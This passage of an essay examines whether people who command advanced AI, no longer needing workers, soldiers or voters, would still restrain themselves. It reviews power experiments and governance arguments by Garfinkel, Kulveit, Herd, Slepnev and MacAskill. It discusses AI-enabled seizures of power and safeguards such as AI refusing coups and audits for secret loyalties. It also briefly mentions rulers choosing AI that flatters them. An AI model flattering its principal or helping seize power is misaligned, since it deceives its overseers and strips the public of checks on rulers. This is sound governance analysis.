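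Comparisons of whole countries are no clearer. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) also found higher offers where people were more integrated into markets, but noted Engel's finding that players in dictator games gave less in more developed countries. Some markets seem to weaken moral restraint. Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered German students €10 to let a laboratory mouse die, and 46 per cent accepted. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, 72 per cent of the sellers would let it die for €10 or less.

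### What the laboratory leaves out

Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average for about two hours. Bendahan and colleagues paid their first group of leaders about $16 for 15 minutes. Being decent required little sacrifice with such small sums, so the experiments may overstate how much people would give up if a fortune or a throne were at stake. Players in dictator games tend to give a somewhat smaller share as the sums grow.

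Larger sums do not make everyone selfish, though. In a study published in 2023, Ryan Dwyer and three colleagues followed 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a wealthy couple. In some of those countries, that is far more than most people receive in a year. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 given to charity. Those asked to keep their spending private were about as generous as those who announced it on Twitter. However, much of the money went to people the recipients knew, and all of them knew that researchers would read their reports of how they spent it.

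Short sessions also reveal little about how power changes people over time. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found in 2016 that people who had just played a long game that rewarded cooperation were more generous afterwards to strangers who could not return the favor. So a check can create a habit that outlasts it, but the researchers measured that habit only minutes later. A ruler has decades to lose it, among courtiers who tell him he deserves everything he takes. But he also has time to tire of luxuries and care more about how people will remember him, and some people expect secure power to improve those who hold it.

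Random selection helps the experiments isolate the effect of power, but it also means that the leaders were ordinary students rather than people who had competed for power. They could choose only from the options on the screen, so they couldn't dismiss the experimenter, silence a follower or arrange to stay in charge for another session. An ethics committee had usually approved even the most harmful option. After the session, the leaders still needed the goodwill of their friends, teachers and landlords.

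## People who command advanced AI and need no one

Anyone who commanded sufficiently advanced AI might not need other people's goodwill. Machines could run his factories, guard his house and put down a revolt against him without being paid or given a vote.

The argument that people who command advanced AI and need no one would be dangerous has three premises. The first is that the powerful have restrained themselves largely because of checks on their power. The second is that AI could do the work of workers, soldiers and officials, so the powerful would neither need other people nor fear them. The third is that without this need or fear, they would have no strong reason to restrain themselves. The argument also assumes that AI obeys its owners.

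History only partly supports the premise about checks. Freed slaves in Guadeloupe and black voters in Louisiana lost their rights once nobody could defend them, but Britain made heavy sacrifices to suppress a slave trade whose victims could not threaten it. Even so, British sympathy for those victims influenced policy partly through votes. If AI let ministers govern without needing voters, the kindness of ordinary people would no longer protect anyone, and people would have to rely on the kindness of the few in charge. The argument could therefore hold even if benevolence drove much of past moral progress.

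### Why democracy may depend on work

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, predicted that democracy would probably decline within the next several centuries, partly because of automation. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and dictators ruled nearly all of them until about two hundred years ago. Other trends, such as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe, reversed after a couple of centuries. Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer, but Garfinkel thinks the rarity of democracy in the past alone makes a major decline more likely than not.

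He also considers a theory of why democracy spread, from later work by Acemoglu and Robinson, though he warns that such theories are hard to confirm and make the forecast less clear. In this theory, factory owners have less to fear from voters than landlords did, and more to fear from strikes, city crowds and conscripts with guns. Workers can't divide up a car factory the way peasants can divide up a landlord's fields, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from public schools because they need educated workers.

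Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes would be useless, and machines could suppress protests. Most people would live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, so voters would have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and it would do less damage to production. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a "valley of democracy" between industrialisation and automation. He gave about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies.

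Automation could give the rich more to lose from democracy. In the worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy reduced the lifetime value of a rich person's income from 30 to 24. If automation left the poor with nothing and gave each rich person 5 units of capital instead of 3, democracy would reduce that value from 50 to 38 at the same 30 per cent tax, a loss of 12 instead of 6. If voters could then tax 60 per cent without driving capital out of the market, the loss would be 24.

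He would still end up with 26, more than he had under democracy before automation. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that growth makes the rich more willing to accept high taxes, because each extra pound matters less to them. He also expects elections to push governments in rich democracies to deal with the disruption. He is more worried about poorer countries, where factories could be lost to richer ones while governments gained better surveillance tools.

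### A state that doesn't need its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond elections. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because neither can function without human work. A state needs workers to pay taxes, officials to apply its laws, and soldiers and police to enforce them. Officials can interpret a harsh law mildly. Soldiers and police can refuse to shoot, or can stand aside while others overthrow the government. Mutinous soldiers helped bring down the tsar in 1917, but an automated army might obey whoever controlled its software.

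This can happen without anyone plotting it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide, and a country may fear losing to its rivals in the same way. If the competition goes far enough, the leaders could lose control too. Taxing AI and sharing the money would feed people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make them dependent on the state. Citizens would live on government payments instead of funding the government through taxes, which would give it leverage over them.

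The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil states, makes a similar argument about what happens when the powerful no longer need to invest in people. In its example from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm many infantry, and power and wealth spread more widely as armies grew. If AI is more like bronze than iron, societies could move back towards rule by a few, whatever their citizens believe.

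*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review, concludes that automated labour and rising inequality are the greatest technological threats to democracy, and that automated armies and easier repression add to the danger. But these forecasts draw on much the same theories of why democracy arose, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

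Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, reject the comparison between governments funded by AI and rentier states. An oil state usually owns the oil and sells it abroad, so it can ignore its citizens. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. If one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would seize its profits and share them. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human work must become worthless. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still hire him, because her time is worth more in court, and AI systems might leave some work to people for the same reason. They accept that this argument could fail if AI and people competed for the same scarce land and energy.

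Their reply works best if many people own AI. If only a few do, they hold the power to shut down production, and other citizens have to rely on elections. A vote to seize a company's profits would also be hard to enforce if the company's machines were stronger than the police. Goldstein and Salib suggest that revolts could remain possible because new technology may give ordinary people powerful weapons. That would preserve a check on rulers, but it would also be dangerous.

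### How much the powerful still need people in late 2026

Employers still need most of their workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI in payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

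SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. AI may not explain all of this, because interest rates also rose sharply that year. Experienced workers could still do great damage by striking, but leverage may shrink first among young people who have never been hired, because they have no job to strike from.

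Armies still need people too. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a huge scale in their war, but both have needed hundreds of thousands of troops.

However, a ruler could escape some checks without automating everything. If he had enough obedient machines to replace the troops who might refuse to fire on a crowd, he could survive a mutiny while still needing millions of workers. The workers could strike, but they could no longer count on the army to change sides.

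### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the risks of AI, asks why we say power corrupts people rather than reveals them. He suggests that people may have evolved to appear altruistic while they need others' approval and to stop once they are secure. His example is Mao Zedong, who struck many people as a sincere idealist in his youth and went on to abuse his power on a vast scale. But Mao spent decades in war and party struggles before he ruled China, so we can't tell from his career whether power exposed his character or those years changed it.

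In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of why idealists become corrupt in power. A young rebel who plans to exploit his tribe will probably give himself away, but one who sincerely believes the old chief is corrupt can win followers. Once in charge, he enjoys power and decides that he deserves more wives and more meat. He then has more children, who inherit his sincerity and his appetite for power. Yudkowsky describes his own rush of pleasure on realising that he could publish a one-sided attack on a journalist who had treated him unfairly. He resisted, and he thinks people can resist the temptation of power in general, but that it is wiser to avoid having unchecked power at all.

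This theory is hard to test. It also doesn't fit easily with Boehm's evidence that hunter-gatherers often killed people who bullied the group, because such killings would have made abusing power a poor way to leave descendants. But if either Wei Dai or Yudkowsky is right, a person's good behaviour before he gains power is weak evidence of how he will use it, even if he sincerely promises to use it well.

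### The case that secure power improves people

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argued in 2026 that absolute power might make most people better. He thinks competition for power has corrupted rulers more than power itself has. Most kings could expect death or torture if they lost power, so they had reason to be ruthless, and their courtiers had reason to lie to them. A person who controlled an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no rivals to fear. That person could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and would have an honest adviser and perhaps centuries to reflect.

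Herd's case requires only that the person in control wish others well slightly more than ill, which Herd thinks is true of the great majority of people. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from one person's rule at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to gain control of such an AI, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. He readily admits that these numbers are guesses, and no ruler has ever been in the position he describes. He does not call the plan safe and would prefer to delay superintelligence, but he thinks that rule by one person may be less dangerous than giving such AI to everybody.

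Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, argues against Herd that subjects have usually fared worse the less power they had. He cites Leopold II, who treated Belgians better than Congolese. Herd could answer that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a man with superintelligent machines would not need people to collect it. Slepnev therefore adds the case of Native Americans. The early United States did not need their labour, and it drove them off their land.

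Slepnev thinks even a ruler with resources to spare might not spend them on us. Such a ruler could create new beings he liked better, or force his religion on the people he had. He would probably choose an AI that flattered him, since rulers have usually preferred yes-men. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask his AI for flattery and would remember asking, which would make it harder to fool himself. But many people knowingly choose newspapers that agree with them and seem untroubled by it.

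If several such rulers competed, Slepnev expects the ones who spent least on ordinary people to win. Herd also considers competition dangerous, and his optimism applies mainly to a single ruler or a small group that cooperates.

Comfort may not lead to moral growth, either. One of Herd's critics imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and meets no difficulty unless he requests it. He would be perfectly safe, but we would not expect him to grow up wise. Herd replied that the ruler wouldn't need to grow morally, because ordinary goodwill would be enough if he told his AI to improve people's lives.

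### Was past cruelty mostly a means to an end?

Herd's optimism depends heavily on his view that people in the past were mostly cruel in order to get something else, such as money or safety. Russian nobles, for instance, exploited their serfs to live well and only rarely out of sadism, though Herd says he learned about serfdom by asking AI models. He blames many deaths on ignorance instead. In the late 1950s a Soviet party boss promised to triple his region's meat production, and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a competent and honest AI would not make that mistake.

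Much of the evidence fits this view. Jamaica's planters wanted sugar, and British employers had workers jailed more often when textile and coal prices were high. Much of the cruelty would have ended if it had stopped being profitable.

But greed and incompetence don't explain everything. In 1944, when Germany was losing the war and badly short of workers, the Nazis and their Hungarian allies deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about two months, and the Nazis murdered most of them on arrival at Auschwitz. Germany gained no security by this. Herd could say that the Nazis acted on absurd beliefs about a Jewish threat, which an honest AI would have corrected. But the AI could have done so only if Hitler had listened to it, and he had never lacked evidence that he was wrong.

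Other motives would also survive in a world of plenty. Revenge doesn't require material gain, as the Japanese officers showed when they beheaded captured airmen after the surrender. A person who wants to be above others needs somebody to be below him, and no amount of wealth removes that need. Herd thinks people who enjoy others' suffering probably make up less than 1 per cent of the population, but he accepts that they are more common among the powerful.

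### Whether cheap generosity is enough

Suppose AI made the economy a thousand times larger and the ruler kept 99 per cent of it. The remaining 1 per cent would still be ten times the size of today's world economy. On this view, a ruler who cared even slightly about other people could make them all very comfortable.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less sure that wealth makes people generous. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some people also want things they can never have enough of, such as galaxies, or more shrines to themselves than a rival has, so even a very rich ruler could regard other people's share as a loss.

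Still, 6 per cent of an enormously larger economy could end poverty many times over if the money went to the people who needed it. The bigger difficulty is that people who receive a gift can't insist on it when the giver changes his mind, as they could if they had a right to it. The American aid cuts of 2025 showed how quickly a rich country can withdraw its help.

Some rights also don't become easier to grant as the powerful get richer. A rich ruler can feed a critic for almost nothing, but if he lets the critic organise an opposition and vote him out, he could lose everything he has, and the more power he holds, the more he would lose. Herd expects a basically decent ruler to allow free speech, but allowing criticism is much easier than accepting dismissal. His argument therefore gives more reason to hope that people under such a ruler would be well fed than that they would be free.

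### Agreement that may not last

Most people today say they value health, prosperity and freedom for everyone, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that it would matter little which of them came to power. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these help with almost any goal, and people may disagree sharply about what to do once they have plenty of both. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

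People also have practical reasons to adopt the morals of those around them, because outcasts find it harder to trade or make allies. Mormon leaders supported polygamy until the US government put the church under severe pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A person with absolute power would not face this kind of pressure.

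But the Mormon example also gives some reason for hope, because church members today seem to reject polygamy sincerely, long after the pressure that changed the rule. Someone who had grown up in a free society might likewise keep its values after gaining power, at least for a while. It is less clear that he would extend them to new cases. Many groups won better treatment partly by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers could design digital minds never to complain.

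### What could replace the lost checks

Some proposals would build restraint into AI itself. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Companies would test the systems for secret loyalties and secure them against tampering, even by senior executives. An AI that refused to help with a coup would limit its commander's power, as soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd.

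But whether laws are just depends on the people who make them. A law-abiding AI in Louisiana in 1898 would have enforced the rules that took the vote from black citizens. Anyone able to retrain an AI could also remove its scruples, so its obedience to the law is a reliable check only if other checks prevent that.

MacAskill therefore also wants to divide control of AI. Armies would buy it from several companies, so that no single supplier could plant a hidden loyalty in all their weapons, and more than one branch of government would oversee its use. Several countries might build the most advanced AI together. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them some bargaining power with whoever is ahead. Citizens could have their own capable AI advisers to help them notice and resist a seizure of power.

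The Intelligence Curse puts more weight on technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, so that they can earn a living and compete with established elites. This would preserve an old check on elites, their need for other people's work, but only while people working with AI can do some things better than AI alone. Employers would have a strong incentive to adopt AI that does those things just as well without people.

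Goldstein and Salib think elections, courts and markets can do much to bring about a good future if governments adapt them. They compare two hypothetical strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20 per cent chance of achieving half the value of the best possible future. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45 per cent of that value. The expected values are 10 and 45 per cent, so the liberal strategy is much better. If the group's chance of success were 90 per cent, as someone with Herd's optimism might believe, the two would be equal. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sure we would have to be of rulers' goodness before giving them total power.

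Liberal institutions would also need new rules. If each AI had a vote, a rich person could buy an election by copying the AIs that support him. Even the old rules may not hold on their own, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take back the vote, and that assumption is least safe when voters can no longer strike or rebel.

Timing therefore matters. Workers, soldiers and voters still have leverage, and nobody knows for certain who will control the most advanced AI, so even powerful people have some reason to want limits on whoever does. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people whose leverage may soon disappear should ask for lasting power and not just money. For example, an income from AI profits would protect them less than an enforceable say in how AI is used.

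### The danger of giving AI to everyone

Spreading power widely could create a worse danger if AI can design weapons. Herd compares AI to a gun that could turn into a nuclear bomb. Suppose a million people each had an AI capable of starting a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so that year is about 63 per cent. With ten such people, it would be about one in 100,000 if they were no more dangerous than anyone else. That seems doubtful if they had fought their way to the top.

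Slepnev replies that defences will improve too. Somebody else's AI could find a cure for an engineered virus, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd doubts that defence will win against every kind of weapon, and one exception might be enough. He thinks only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent an attack, and whoever ran the surveillance would have much the same power that giving many people AI was supposed to prevent.

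Both men would rather avoid these extremes. Many people could use powerful AI, with elected governments limiting the most dangerous uses and several independent bodies controlling the systems themselves. But a balance among those bodies would mainly protect them from one another. Russia's nobles were strong enough to murder a tsar, and they used their strength partly to keep their serfs. Ordinary people would be safer only if they kept some way to remove those in control.
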